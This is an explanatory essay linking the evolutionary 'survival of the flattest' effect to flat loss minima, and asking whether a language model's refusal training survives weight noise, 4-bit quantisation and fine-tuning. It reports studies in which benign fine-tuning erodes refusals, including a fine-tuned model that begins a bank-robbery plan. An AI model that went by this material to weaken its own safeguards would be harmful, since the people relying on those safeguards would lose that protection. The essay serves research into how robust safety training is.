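# Survival of the flattest and flat loss minima: does flatness keep a model's safety training intact?

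## The evolutionary result, flat minima and safety training

In evolutionary biology, survival of the flattest means that when copying errors are frequent, an organism that replicates slowly but tolerates mutation well can displace one that replicates faster but tolerates it badly. Machine learning has a similar idea, the flat minimum, where small changes to a trained neural network's weights (the numbers it learned) barely affect its performance. Together, these ideas suggest that a language model trained into a flat region should keep what it has learned, including its habit of declining harmful requests, when someone later disturbs its weights.

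### Genotypes and fitness landscapes

A genotype is an organism's full hereditary sequence, which for a virus is the order of the letters in its RNA or DNA. Mutations are random changes that arise during copying, such as one letter replacing another. Under selection, genotypes that leave more copies make up a growing share of the population. Biologists call a genotype's rate of replication its fitness, and they picture fitness as height in a landscape where every point on the ground is a possible genotype and similar genotypes lie close together. A well-adapted organism sits on or near a peak, so most mutations that affect fitness reduce it.

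How much fitness a population loses this way depends on how often mutations occur and how steep the peak is. RNA viruses are the standard example of frequent mutation. Lauring and Andino (2010), in *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses*, put the viruses' error rate at roughly one mutation per 10,000 letters copied, orders of magnitude above that of nearly all DNA-based organisms. In vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, about 60% of spontaneous mutations are harmful. At such rates a single founding virus soon produces a population of related sequences, called a quasispecies, and its prospects depend on how well its mutants replicate as well as on how fast it does.

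When mutation is rare, the genotype on the highest fitness peak wins because nearly all its offspring are exact copies. Above a critical mutation rate, a genotype on a lower but broader peak can win instead, because its mutants are almost as fit as it is, while mutants of the genotype on the higher, narrower peak are much less fit than their parent.

Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, saw this happen among self-replicating computer programs and named it "survival of the flattest". In Caltech's announcement of the result, Wilke described it as a trade of replication speed for robustness against mutation. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* explains that at high mutation rates, robustness is a component of fitness, like copying speed. Natural selection therefore works as it always does, and the flattest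 do not win in place of the fittest, as the name might suggest. Flatness is an advantage only while mutations keep occurring.

### Weights, loss and the shape of a minimum

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on given data. For a language model, the usual loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats.

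The loss of a network with only one weight can be plotted as a curve, with the weight along the bottom and the loss up the side. The bottom of a valley in this curve is a minimum, where no small change to the weight lowers the loss. Suppose the curve has two equally deep valleys, a narrow one, called a sharp minimum, and a wide one, called a flat minimum. Near the bottom, each is roughly a parabola, so moving the weight a distance *d* from the minimum raises the loss by about ½*hd*², where *h* is the curvature. If *h* is 200 in the narrow valley and 2 in the wide one, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by about 1 in the narrow valley and 0.01 in the wide one.

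Turning the graph upside down gives a fitness landscape with a narrow peak and a broad one. It turns out not to matter much that genotypes are strings of letters while weights are continuous numbers. An appendix to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs (2026)* reworks the biological effect for continuous traits, with mutations drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and a flatter peak can still dominate a taller one.

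A real network has billions of axes instead of one, so researchers choose a single direction, move all the weights along it together, and plot the result at each distance. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, did this along random directions for several chat models. Their curves have a level floor with steep walls, a shape they call a basin. Inside the basin the model's score on each test barely changes, and outside it the model's abilities collapse. The walls look steep partly because Chen and colleagues marked each answer simply as right or wrong. When they plotted likelihoods instead, the curves were smooth. The choice of direction matters even more. Random directions gave nearly identical curves, but a deliberate search for the most damaging direction found one where performance dropped sharply almost at once, so a minimum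 can be flat in almost every direction and still be sharp in a few.

### Safety training and three ways to disturb it

After its initial training on a vast body of text, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests, so developers add one through further training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on example answers to instructions, then on human judgements of which of two answers is better, often using reinforcement learning to reward the preferred kind. The safety part of this training teaches the model to recognise harmful requests and refuse them.

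Researchers commonly measure how well safety training worked by the attack success rate. They give the model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each reply safe or unsafe. The rate is the share of requests that get an unsafe reply. A lower rate generally means a safer model, but a badly damaged model that produces gibberish also scores low, so careful researchers count incoherent replies separately.

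The judge also introduces error. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, forced a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to open its replies with a few words of compliance, then compared a judge model's labels with human ones. The judge labelled 21.1% of the replies harmful, compared with 38.3% in the human labels. The gap arose largely because the length limit cut off many replies just after they began to comply. Comparing one model before and after a change, with the same requests and judge, is more reliable than either rate alone.

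Three kinds of change to the weights matter here. The simplest is weight noise, which adds an independent random number, usually Gaussian, to each weight. It is mainly a research tool, and is the closest equivalent of mutation in a network.

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, about a quarter of the size of the original, in which each weight takes one of sixteen values. In the format Kaya mainly tested, each group of 64 weights shares a scale. If the weights in one group run from −0.08 to 0.07, the sixteen permitted values are 0.01 apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves each weight by at most 0.005.

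Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, such as a company's customer-service transcripts. It can adjust every weight, but more often it trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The most common technique for this is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

### Why it matters whether safety training survives

Many developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone who downloads them can alter them. Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing models, reported more than two million public models. Many are modified versions of other developers' models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem (2025)* traces 146 derivatives to a single IBM release, Granite 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives, with 151,448 in an August 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. It gained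 about 180 to 210 a day over the first seven months of that year. Totals depend on how derivatives are counted, and Alibaba's own figure, in Fortune (2026), is above 300,000.

An undated table on the site, *hf derivatives monthly*, breaks down a slightly smaller Qwen total of 134,553 by type, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 other fine-tuned models and 9,564 quantised copies. Further training is therefore by far the most common alteration by number of published versions, but one popular quantised copy can serve a great many people. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found fivefold growth in quantisation in Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, along with a new layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt the major models for everyone else. These counts overstate the number of copies that could lose their refusals, because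 some parent models have had no safety training. They do show that people often run a different version from the one the developer tested. Kaya observes that the people who make compressed copies usually check capability but assume that refusal still works.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when no one intends it to. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data: general instructions, coding tasks, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least ten percentage points higher than their original models did.

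Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it with 200 steps of LoRA training on 1,600 examples. When the examples were general instructions or coding tasks, compliance rose to between 34% and 59%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. When they were mathematics or medical questions, it stayed between 0.3% and 1.4%. For example, the original model and a copy trained on the mathematics problems both decline to give instructions for robbing a bank, while a copy trained on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, starts on a numbered plan. Neither dataset suggests that robbing banks is acceptable, and the amount of training can't explain the difference because both copies had the same number of steps and examples.

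### The prediction in four links

Researchers have already compared the two fields, at least in part. Based on their work on basins, Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning that stays inside a basin should preserve a model's earlier abilities, including safety. The full prediction, that evolutionary theory implies a model will keep refusing harmful requests, depends on four links, and any of them could fail even if the others hold.

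1. Training ends in flat regions. In evolution, mutation supplies the preference for flatness, by penalising narrow peaks in every generation. Ordinary training has no competing population and adds no mutations to the weights, so something else has to do that work. The usual candidate is the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, the everyday form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of data. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity (2025)* likens its tendency to settle in flatter minima to survival of the flattest.

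2. Flat regions tolerate weight changes. Very close to a minimum this is true by definition. The uncertainty is about distance, because the parabola in the one-weight picture describes only the neighbourhood of the valley floor, and rounding or a few hundred training steps may carry the weights beyond it. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD (2023)* offers a reason why tolerance might reach further: flatness may reflect redundancy, with several features of the network doing the same job, so that damage to one leaves the others to carry on.

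3. The safety behaviour is flat there, and not only the general loss. Fitness is a single quantity, and any trait that an organism needs in order to replicate already counts towards it. A language model's general loss is an average over a great deal of text, in which refusals may play a very small part. On the one-weight graph, attack success rate would be a second curve over the same axis, and nothing obliges it to be level wherever the loss is level. Chen and colleagues plotted safety separately from general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The safety basin was as wide as the general one in their Llama and Qwen models and considerably narrower in their Mistral model.

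4. Fine-tuning resembles the random change that flatness protects against. Mutations arise without regard to their effect on fitness. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, work out what would follow if fine-tuning were equally aimless. Suppose that safety depends on *d* sensitive directions in a model with *n* weights. A random step then has, on average, a fraction *d*/*n* of its squared length in those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that is one part in eight million, and the harm would be negligible. Gradient descent, however, chooses its steps to lower the loss on the new data. Chen and colleagues expect safety to survive when the new data resemble the data the model originally trained on, which is a stricter condition than the new data being harmless.

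How many of these links are in doubt depends on the kind of weight change. Gaussian noise is random, so the fourth link holds automatically and only the first three are in doubt. For fine-tuning, all four need support. Quantisation falls somewhere between, because nobody chooses the rounding error to produce a particular effect, but the weights and the format determine it completely. Kaya's experiments examine whether such an error affects refusals differently from random noise of equal size.

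## How a broad plateau can beat a higher peak

The evolutionary half of the prediction is based on a short calculation that shows why a slower replicator can displace a faster one and at what mutation rate this starts to happen.

### The quasispecies equation

Manfred Eigen introduced the basic model in 1971 to describe long genomes that copy themselves with errors. It follows the share *xᵢ* of the population that has genotype *i*:

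rate of change of *xᵢ* = Σⱼ *wⱼ qⱼᵢ xⱼ* − *φxᵢ*

Each genotype *j* makes copies at a rate *wⱼ*, its fitness, and a fraction *qⱼᵢ* of those copies have genotype *i*. The sum therefore includes every new *i*, whether its parent was also an *i* or another genotype whose copy mutated. The last term represents competition. Subtracting *φxᵢ*, where *φ* is the average fitness of the population, keeps the shares adding up to one, as in a vessel of fixed size where each new arrival displaces an existing one.

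Competition shrinks the numbers of all genotypes by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their ratios. In *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, Jain and Krug (2006) therefore drop the last term and track raw numbers instead of shares. This leaves a matrix, a table whose entries *wⱼqⱼᵢ* combine copying with mutation. Multiplying the current numbers by this matrix gives the rate at which each number grows.

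Certain mixtures of genotypes, the matrix's eigenvectors, keep the same proportions as they grow. Each has its own growth rate, called its eigenvalue, and any starting population is a combination of these mixtures. If one grows at a rate of 1.0 and the next at 0.9, the ratio of the first to the second increases about 150-fold in 50 units of time. Eventually the mixture with the largest eigenvalue makes up practically the whole population. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* cites the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which guarantees that this eigenvalue is a positive real number and that its mixture contains no negative amounts, so a real population can take that form. This mixture is the group of related genotypes with the highest overall growth rate, and it may not include the fastest-growing single genotype.

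### The critical mutation rate

The simplest case has two regions, a narrow peak with fitness *w*₁ and a broad plateau with lower fitness *w*₂. In each region a share *v* of mutations is harmless, and the rest are lethal. No mutation leads from one region to the other, and no back mutation reverses a lethal one.

Wilke (2001), in *Selection for Fitness vs. Selection for Robustness in RNA Secondary Structure Folding*, works out how many copies survive. If each letter of the genome has a probability *m* of being miscopied, it suffers a lethal mutation with probability *m*(1 − *v*). All *l* letters escape with probability (1 − *m*(1 − *v*)) multiplied by itself *l* times, which for small *m* is very close to exp(−*ml*(1 − *v*)). The product *ml* is the mutation rate *U*, the average number of new mutations per copy. The effective growth rate of a region is therefore

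*w* · exp(−*U*(1 − *v*))

No mutations connect the two regions, so the relevant eigenvalues are their effective growth rates, and the population in the region with the higher rate takes over.

If no mutation were harmless, both regions would keep the same fraction of their copies, exp(−*U*), and the higher peak would always win. Motoo Kimura and Takeo Maruyama derived that factor in 1966 for the case where the fastest genotype has no harmless mutations. According to Wilke and Adami's *Evolution of mutational robustness* (2003), population geneticists then treated it as the general answer for more than thirty years.

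With different values of *v*, the two growth rates are equal at the critical mutation rate

*U*\* = ln(*w*₁/*w*₂) / (*v*₂ − *v*₁)

Suppose the peak has *w*₁ = 1.5 and *v*₁ = 0.2, and the plateau has *w*₂ = 1 and *v*₂ = 0.6. Then *U*\* is 0.405/0.4, or about 1.01 mutations per copy.

| Mutation rate *U* | Peak's effective growth | Plateau's effective growth | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 1.000 | Peak |
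| 0.5 | 1.005 | 0.819 | Peak |
| 1.01 | 0.667 | 0.667 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.303 | 0.449 | Plateau |

At *U* = 2, only 20% of the peak's copies are viable, against 45% of the plateau's, so the plateau produces more viable copies even though the peak copies 50% faster. The fitness values here are relative. If they counted offspring per generation, both populations would be dying out at *U* = 2. Multiplying both fitnesses by ten would prevent this without changing *U*\*, because the fitnesses enter the formula only as a ratio.

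The formula also limits how large a speed advantage robustness can overcome. Since *v*₂ − *v*₁ can't exceed 1, the plateau can win only if *w*₁/*w*₂ is below exp(*U*). Jain and Krug list mutation rates of 0.0025 per genome for the bacterium *E. coli* and 6.5 for Qβ, an RNA virus that infects bacteria. At the bacterium's rate, a peak that replicates just 0.25% faster can't lose to any plateau, however broad. A plateau could in principle win at the virus's rate even if it replicated several hundred times more slowly than the peak. Peter Schuster and Jörg Swetina, who described the effect in 1988, had concentrated on peaks of nearly equal height. Wilke's contribution was partly to show that the heights can differ greatly if the robustness also does.

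Wilke checked the formula against simulated RNA molecules 62 letters long. Molecules that folded into one shape replicated at a rate of 1 and had a robustness of 0.442, while those that folded into another replicated at 1.1 and had a robustness of 0.366. The formula predicts that the slower, more robust molecules take over above about 1.25 mutations per copy, or an error rate of 2% per letter, and the simulated populations switched at about that rate.

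Those populations started with equal numbers of both shapes. In nature, the slower type would usually start as a single mutant among faster rivals. Wilke found that its chance of taking over is then *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its fractional advantage in effective growth. In the worked example at *U* = 2, that chance is about one in three. It is this high because four-fifths of the established population are dead mutants, so the faster rivals produce far fewer births than their copying speed alone would produce.

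### Peaks with slopes

Real mutations are rarely either harmless or lethal, as Wilke and Adami acknowledge. Pathiraja and Wacker (2024), in *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations*, solve a version in which fitness falls smoothly, with the square of the distance from the peak. Each population's growth rate is the height of its peak minus a penalty proportional to *σ*/*γ*, where *σ* is the typical size of a mutation and *γ* is the width of the peak. The penalty is therefore ten times larger for a peak one-tenth as wide. Without mutation the penalty is zero, and the population on the higher peak grows faster.

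The number of dimensions also matters. For a bell-shaped peak, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives a formula in which each dimension multiplies the growth rate by the same factor below one. If the typical mutation in each dimension is a tenth of the peak's width, that factor is about 0.95, so a population loses about 5% of its growth rate in one dimension and more than 99% in 100 dimensions. On a peak ten times as wide, it would keep about 61% in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, a modestly wider peak can therefore beat a much higher one, provided it is wider in most directions.

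Wolff and Krug (2009), in *Robustness and epistasis in mutation-selection models*, consider a plateau with an edge, where a genotype can have up to a fixed number of wrong letters without losing fitness. They find that in long genomes, the reduction in the mutation penalty depends on the fraction of letters that can be wrong, rather than the number. Tolerating 100 wrong letters out of 1,000 cuts the penalty by 60%, but tolerating 100 out of 100,000 cuts it by only about 6%.

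### Neutral networks

So far we have treated every genotype on a plateau as equally robust, but in practice some have many equally fit neighbours and others have few. Biologists call a set of equally fit genotypes linked by single mutations a neutral network. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) showed that a large population gathers in the most densely connected parts of such a network.

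A network of five genotypes is enough to show this. One genotype is in the middle and has the other four as neutral neighbours, while each outer genotype has only the middle one. If the population were spread evenly, the average individual would have 1.6 neutral neighbours. But the outer genotypes lose more of their offspring to harmful mutations, and the middle one receives mutants from all four. At equilibrium, a third of the population is in the middle and a sixth is at each outer position, so the average rises to 2. This average equals the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else.

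van Nimwegen and colleagues tested this on a network of 51,028 RNA sequences, each 18 letters long, that all fold into the same shape. Each sequence has 54 possible single-letter mutants. On average 12.0 of them keep the shape, but the theory predicted that an evolving population would average 15.7, which is 31% higher. Simulated populations converged on that figure whether they began at a sequence with 24 neutral neighbours or one with 5.

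The population's robustness therefore depends on the shape of the network and, as long as mutants are plentiful, not on the mutation rate. So Wilke could treat *v* as a constant in the formula for *U*\*, using the population's average instead of the network's.

The effect has limits. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) finds that the gain depends on the network's layout, and that there is no gain under "house of cards" mutation, in which a mutant's properties are unrelated to its parent's. On the flat-topped peaks that Jain and Krug describe, most of the population sits near the edge of the plateau rather than at its centre, because far more genotypes lie there. The pull towards robust genotypes only makes the edge less crowded than it would otherwise be.

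### The error threshold

The critical mutation rate is different from the error threshold, which is the rate above which a population can no longer hold a peak. In the standard example, one genotype has fitness *w*₁ and every other genotype has a lower but nonzero fitness *w*₂. Jain and Krug show that the population stays near the favoured genotype only while *U* is below ln(*w*₁/*w*₂). For a tenfold advantage, that is about 2.3 mutations per copy. Above the threshold, the population spreads over the whole space of sequences, and its make-up no longer shows where the peak was. Calculations in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) for sequences of 5 to 100 letters show that this change becomes more abrupt as the sequences get longer.

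Channon, Aston and colleagues (2011), in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, simulated a landscape with a narrow peak and a lower, broader one, and measured the mutation rate at which populations lost each. In populations of 100, nearly all runs lost the narrow peak when the mutation rate reached 1.08% per letter, but they lost the broad one as reliably only at 1.85%. Survival of the flattest happens between these two rates.

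Setting *v*₁ = 0 and *v*₂ = 1 in the formula for *U*\* gives ln(*w*₁/*w*₂), the error threshold of the single peak. The rest of sequence space then acts as a plateau so broad that no mutation can leave it. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* therefore argues that crossing the error threshold is a special case of survival of the flattest, in which the competitors belong to one quasispecies and mutation links them. It proposes keeping the name "survival of the flattest" for contests between separate quasispecies. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, instead apply "error threshold" to any point at which a fitter type gives way to a more robust one, which would include *U*\*.

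Bull and colleagues also distinguish both thresholds from extinction. Relative growth rates determine which type wins, whereas extinction follows when even the best type leaves fewer than one viable offspring per parent. They add that if mutation can restore the fitter type, the two largest eigenvalues approach each other without crossing, so one type replaces the other gradually over a range of mutation rates.

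### What the derivation needs

The result holds only under certain conditions. A system that lacks one of them may have flat regions but no tendency to end up in them.

- There must be many replicators in competition. A region's growth rate is an average over a cloud of mutants, and the cloud exists only if population size times mutation rate is well above one. In much smaller populations, van Nimwegen and colleagues show, everyone shares one genotype at a time and the population wanders over the neutral network at random. It then visits all parts equally, and the 31% gain in robustness disappears.

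- Mutation must continue in every generation. Suppose that the mutations in the worked example came in a single burst at *U* = 2 and then stopped. The plateau would come out of it with more than twice the peak's share of viable copies, but the peak, copying 1.5 times as fast, would draw level in about two generations.

- Selection must keep acting on the same trait. Robustness here means that mutations leave replication unharmed, and it covers nothing else. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* recalls a case that Eigen and colleagues studied, a stretch of genome with no influence on replication. Mutations there cost nothing, so the stretch varies freely, however robust the rest of the organism may be.

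- The population must have a real choice between the two regions. Both types have to be present, or mutation has to be able to produce the missing one. The slower type must also be the more robust, and must pass that robustness on to its descendants. If the higher peak is also the broader one, no positive value of *U*\* exists and the same genotypes win at every mutation rate.

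## What evolution experiments found, and when the effect fails

Researchers test the theory by making a fast, fragile replicator compete with a slow, robust one for the same resources while controlling the mutation rate. The first experiments used computer programs, and experiments a few years later used viroids and viruses.

### Self-replicating programs

Wilke and colleagues ran their 2001 experiment in Avida, software in which each organism is a short program that copies itself. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) describes the set-up. Each genome is a list of instructions drawn from a set of 28. The organisms compete for processor time, so those that copy themselves faster leave more offspring. Copying errors swap one instruction for another or, according to Caltech's account, duplicate a stretch of the program. The experimenters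 set no target for evolution to reach.

The team founded two populations from each of 40 ancestors. The populations in each pair differed only in mutation rate, which was 0.5 mutations per genome per copy in one and 2 in the other. After 1,000 generations, the genotypes from the low-mutation populations tended to replicate faster. They were more than 1.5 times as fast in 12 of the 40 pairs and, according to Wilke and Adami, more than ten times as fast in two of those 12.

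The two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs then competed directly for 50 generations, starting in equal numbers in a population of 3,600. At low mutation rates the faster genotype won, but at higher rates the slower one drove it to extinction in all 12 pairs. The mutation rate at which the outcome switched ranged from about 0.9 to 3.6 mutations per genome, depending on the pair.

To measure robustness, the team recorded how each strain's average fitness fell as the mutation rate rose. The slower strain's curve starts lower but falls less steeply, so the two curves cross, and the crossing point predicts the mutation rate at which the slower strain begins to win. In the pair that Wilke and Adami plot, the curves cross at about 1.25 mutations per genome. Without this prediction, the explanation could be circular, because "robust" might just mean whichever strain won.

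Wilke and Adami say they don't fully understand what made these programs robust. Robustness also rose when genome length stayed fixed, so the programs didn't need useless padding to absorb some of the errors. The programs seem to have gained redundancy and lost some highly optimised functions.

Comas and colleagues later reran the contests with the same 12 pairs. They confirmed that slower genotypes can win, but found that the critical mutation rate depended on the random priorities Avida gives organisms at the start so that they don't all try to copy themselves at once. Wilke and colleagues had used one fixed list of priorities for each pair. With those lists, Comas and colleagues got nearly the same critical rates as the original study. With a new random list for every run, the average critical rate rose from about 1.4 to 2.0. The rate rose in eight pairs, stayed the same in two and fell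 from 3.5 to 0.5 in one. The last pair showed no clear pattern. Each setting had only six runs, so the figures for individual pairs are rough.

Comas and colleagues concluded that real viruses probably mutate too slowly for the effect to occur. Their table of published estimates gives 1.07 mutations per genome for vesicular stomatitis virus, 0.81 for poliovirus and 0.22 for HIV. But all 12 pairs differed in speed by at least 50%, and the critical rate depends on the size of that difference. According to the formula for *U*\*, the critical rate for a 10% speed advantage is less than a quarter of the rate for a 50% advantage, if the difference in robustness is the same. The rerun makes it unlikely that natural mutation rates could reverse a large speed advantage, but it did not test small ones.

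### Viroids and viruses

In 2003, Wilke and Adami knew of no clear demonstration of survival of the flattest in a virus. The most cited study involved a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus that took over when it began as a tenth of the population, but not as a thousandth. Its rivals might have held it back because they were more robust to mutations. But it might also have died out by chance while rare, or had an advantage only when common, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

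Codoñer and colleagues tried a more direct test in 2006 with viroids, infectious RNA molecules that attack plants and carry no genes for proteins. According to the review *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases*, one viroid species multiplied quickly but was brittle, meaning that few single-letter mutations left its predicted folded shape unchanged. The other multiplied slowly but tolerated many more mutations. The brittle species had the advantage in ordinary plants, but the robust one had it under ultraviolet light, which causes mutations. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) describes the result more cautiously, as an improvement in the slow species' relative fitness that is compatible with the theory. Robustness may not explain the result, because the two species differ in other ways too and ultraviolet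 light affects the plant as well as the viroid.

Sanjuán and colleagues ran a more controlled test with two populations of the same virus, vesicular stomatitis virus. One population came from a genome that had been assembled from several isolates and had never spread in nature or the laboratory. The other came from a natural isolate with a long laboratory history. Their genomes differed at 54 letters. The researchers grew both in the same conditions for about 100 generations. Another 50 generations brought no further improvement, so each population had probably settled on its own fitness peak.

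They then estimated the fitness of 1,000 viruses from each population by the size of the patch of cells each one killed. The artificial population contained the fittest viruses but also a long tail of unfit ones. Fitness in the natural population clustered around intermediate values, even though its genomes carried about twice as many mutations. A low mutation rate could have explained the narrow spread of fitness but not the extra mutations, so robustness was the better explanation.

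The artificial population won when the two competed under ordinary conditions. The researchers then added 5-fluorouracil, a drug that raises the virus's error rate. The natural population did better as the dose rose, and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. It also did better with a second drug, 5-azacytidine. Simulations based only on the fitness of individual viruses predicted that the artificial population would win, so measuring individual fitness wasn't enough to identify the winner.

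Sanjuán and colleagues sequenced both populations after three rounds of growth at a high dose to check whether the natural virus had won just because it kept more of the drug out of its genome. The natural population still had more mutations, about 9.6 per 10,000 letters compared with 7.1. The artificial population's mutations had increased more from their starting level, roughly fivefold against threefold, so the two may well have differed somewhat in how much of the drug they took up. Sanjuán and colleagues argue that this can't explain the reversal, because the winner was still the more heavily mutated of the two.

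This is good evidence that a high mutation rate can favour a robust virus over a faster one, but it isn't evidence that a high mutation rate makes viruses robust, because the natural population was already robust before exposure to the drug. Extra robustness also doesn't always help. *Effects of Arbovirus Multi-Host Life Cycles on Dinucleotide and Codon Usage Patterns* reviews attempts to alter robustness in single-host viruses and reports that lowering it weakens the virus while raising it has little effect.

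### Small populations

In small populations, chance can outweigh an advantage in average growth rate. Forster, Adami and Wilke looked for the point where this happens in *Quasispecies can exist under neutral drift at finite population sizes*. They simulated RNA molecules 75 letters long. All molecules that folded into the right shape replicated at the same speed, so selection could improve only their robustness. At one mutation per copy, populations of 100, 300 and 1,000 made sudden gains in average fitness as they found more robust parts of the network. The evidence was much less clear in populations of 30. Forster and colleagues estimate that selection for robustness is dependable when population size multiplied by mutation rate is about 30 or more, and that it fades gradually below that.

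Population size may also shift the critical mutation rate. Aston, Channon and colleagues found that the critical rate depended exponentially on population size in their simulations. Comas and colleagues varied their populations from 250 to 10,000 and found a statistically significant relationship in only one of the digital organisms.

In small asexual populations, slightly harmful mutations can also spread by chance and build up over time, a process called Muller's ratchet. *Quasispecies theory for finite populations* (2010) attributes the process to finite population size, which the basic quasispecies model leaves out by assuming an infinite population.

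Small populations can evolve some protection against this, but through a different mechanism. LaBar and Adami, in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, evolved 100 Avida populations of 100 organisms and 100 populations of 10,000, all for 100,000 generations. They then took the most common genotype from each and kept it in populations of 50 for another 1,000 generations. Genotypes from the small populations lost a median of 1% of their fitness, while those from the large populations lost 6%.

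The difference was in how many mutations were slightly harmful, which LaBar and Adami define as reducing fitness by less than 5%. These made up a median of 11% of possible mutations in the genotypes from small populations and 31% in those from large ones. Selection can remove a very harmful mutation even from a small population, but it often fails to remove a slightly harmful one. A small population can therefore stay on a steep peak more easily than on one with gentle slopes, which is nearly the opposite of survival of the flattest. This doesn't require competition between types, because a small population that drifts onto a gentler peak loses fitness until it leaves.

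Average robustness couldn't have revealed this difference, because across all possible single mutations, the typical mutant kept about 61% of its parent's fitness in both groups. The difference depended on whether the damage came in a few large steps or many small ones.

### Short contests and mixed outcomes

Even in a large population, robustness takes time to become an advantage. In *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate*, Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012) compare a neutral network to a wooded island. Seeds that land in the sea are lost, like harmful mutants. Robustness is how few seeds the island loses each year once the trees have settled into a stable pattern. Blundell and colleagues add a second property, regularity, which is how few seeds it loses while the trees are still spreading from the first seed. A long, thin island loses more seeds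 during this stage than a round one.

In their model, a population that starts with *N*₀ members eventually has

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · *q* · *hᵗ*

members after *t* generations, where *h* is the growth per generation and *q*, the regularity, is at most 1. If network 1 grows faster but network 2 is more regular, network 1 takes the lead only after

*t* = ln(*q*₂/*q*₁) / ln(*h*₁/*h*₂)

generations. Two of the networks that Blundell and colleagues simulated had regularities of about 0.25 and 0.70. If the less regular one grew 1% faster per generation, it would need just over 100 generations to catch up, and a change of environment before then would leave it behind. Robustness gives no hint of which networks are regular, since the two properties turned out to be uncorrelated. When Blundell and colleagues simulated the evolution of a small RNA enzyme, the more regular versions had the biggest populations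 despite growing more slowly.

In other simulations, steep quasispecies have won outright. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, flat and steep quasispecies with similar overall replication rates competed in every combination, and the steep ones won all but one, in which the mutation rate was very close to their error threshold. Parasitic sequences were much more abundant among the flat types, which may help explain their losses. The two-region formula leaves out parasites and every other way competitors affect each other, except by taking up space.

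In the basic theory, a fast type and a robust one can coexist only when the mutation rate is exactly at the critical value. *Metabolic trade-offs and the maintenance of the fittest and the flattest* (2011) models organisms in which a metabolic trade-off leaves the fittest type with unfit mutants and makes a less fit type more robust. Such trade-offs can maintain both types. The paper offers this as an explanation for why genetically near-identical bacteria use different metabolic strategies. It also questions whether it is safe to treat infections with drugs that cause mutations. Sanjuán and colleagues raise a related concern about viruses, because their robust virus population withstood such a drug better.

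### Long genomes lose functions one at a time

A real genome has many genes, and a population can become more robust by losing the function of one. Tannenbaum and Shakhnovich, in *Solution of the Quasispecies Model for an Arbitrary Gene Network*, work out when this happens in an infinitely long genome where each gene works only if its sequence is exactly right. An organism with a broken gene replicates more slowly, but it is the flatter competitor because further mutations in that gene do it no harm.

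Their equations give a simple condition for a gene to survive. Suppose the gene takes up a fraction *α* of the genome and multiplies fitness by *r*. Organisms that still have it outgrow those that have lost it only while

*U* < ln(*r*) / *α*

This is the formula for *U*\* again, with *α* as the difference in robustness. A gene that fills a tenth of the genome survives up to about 1.8 mutations per copy if it raises fitness by 20%, but only up to about 0.5 if it raises fitness by 5%. As the mutation rate increases, the population loses one gene after another until none are left, which Tannenbaum and Shakhnovich call an error cascade.

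So survival of the flattest can itself cause a population to lose functions, as can its failure. Selection for robustness protects the overall growth rate, and a function that adds little to growth for the length of the sequence encoding it may help less than mutations in that sequence hurt.

Very long genomes also make losses hard to reverse. A long gene can break in a huge number of ways, but only one sequence restores it, so in the limit of infinite length repair never happens. Parts of the landscape are then cut off from each other, so where a population ends up can depend on where it began, even if a better region exists elsewhere. Tannenbaum and Shakhnovich warn against applying this too literally, because in a finite genome a population that mutation has pushed off its peak can eventually mutate back.

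### When selection stops

A gene that no longer affects fitness has *r* = 1, so its limit is zero and any mutation rate above that will eventually destroy it.

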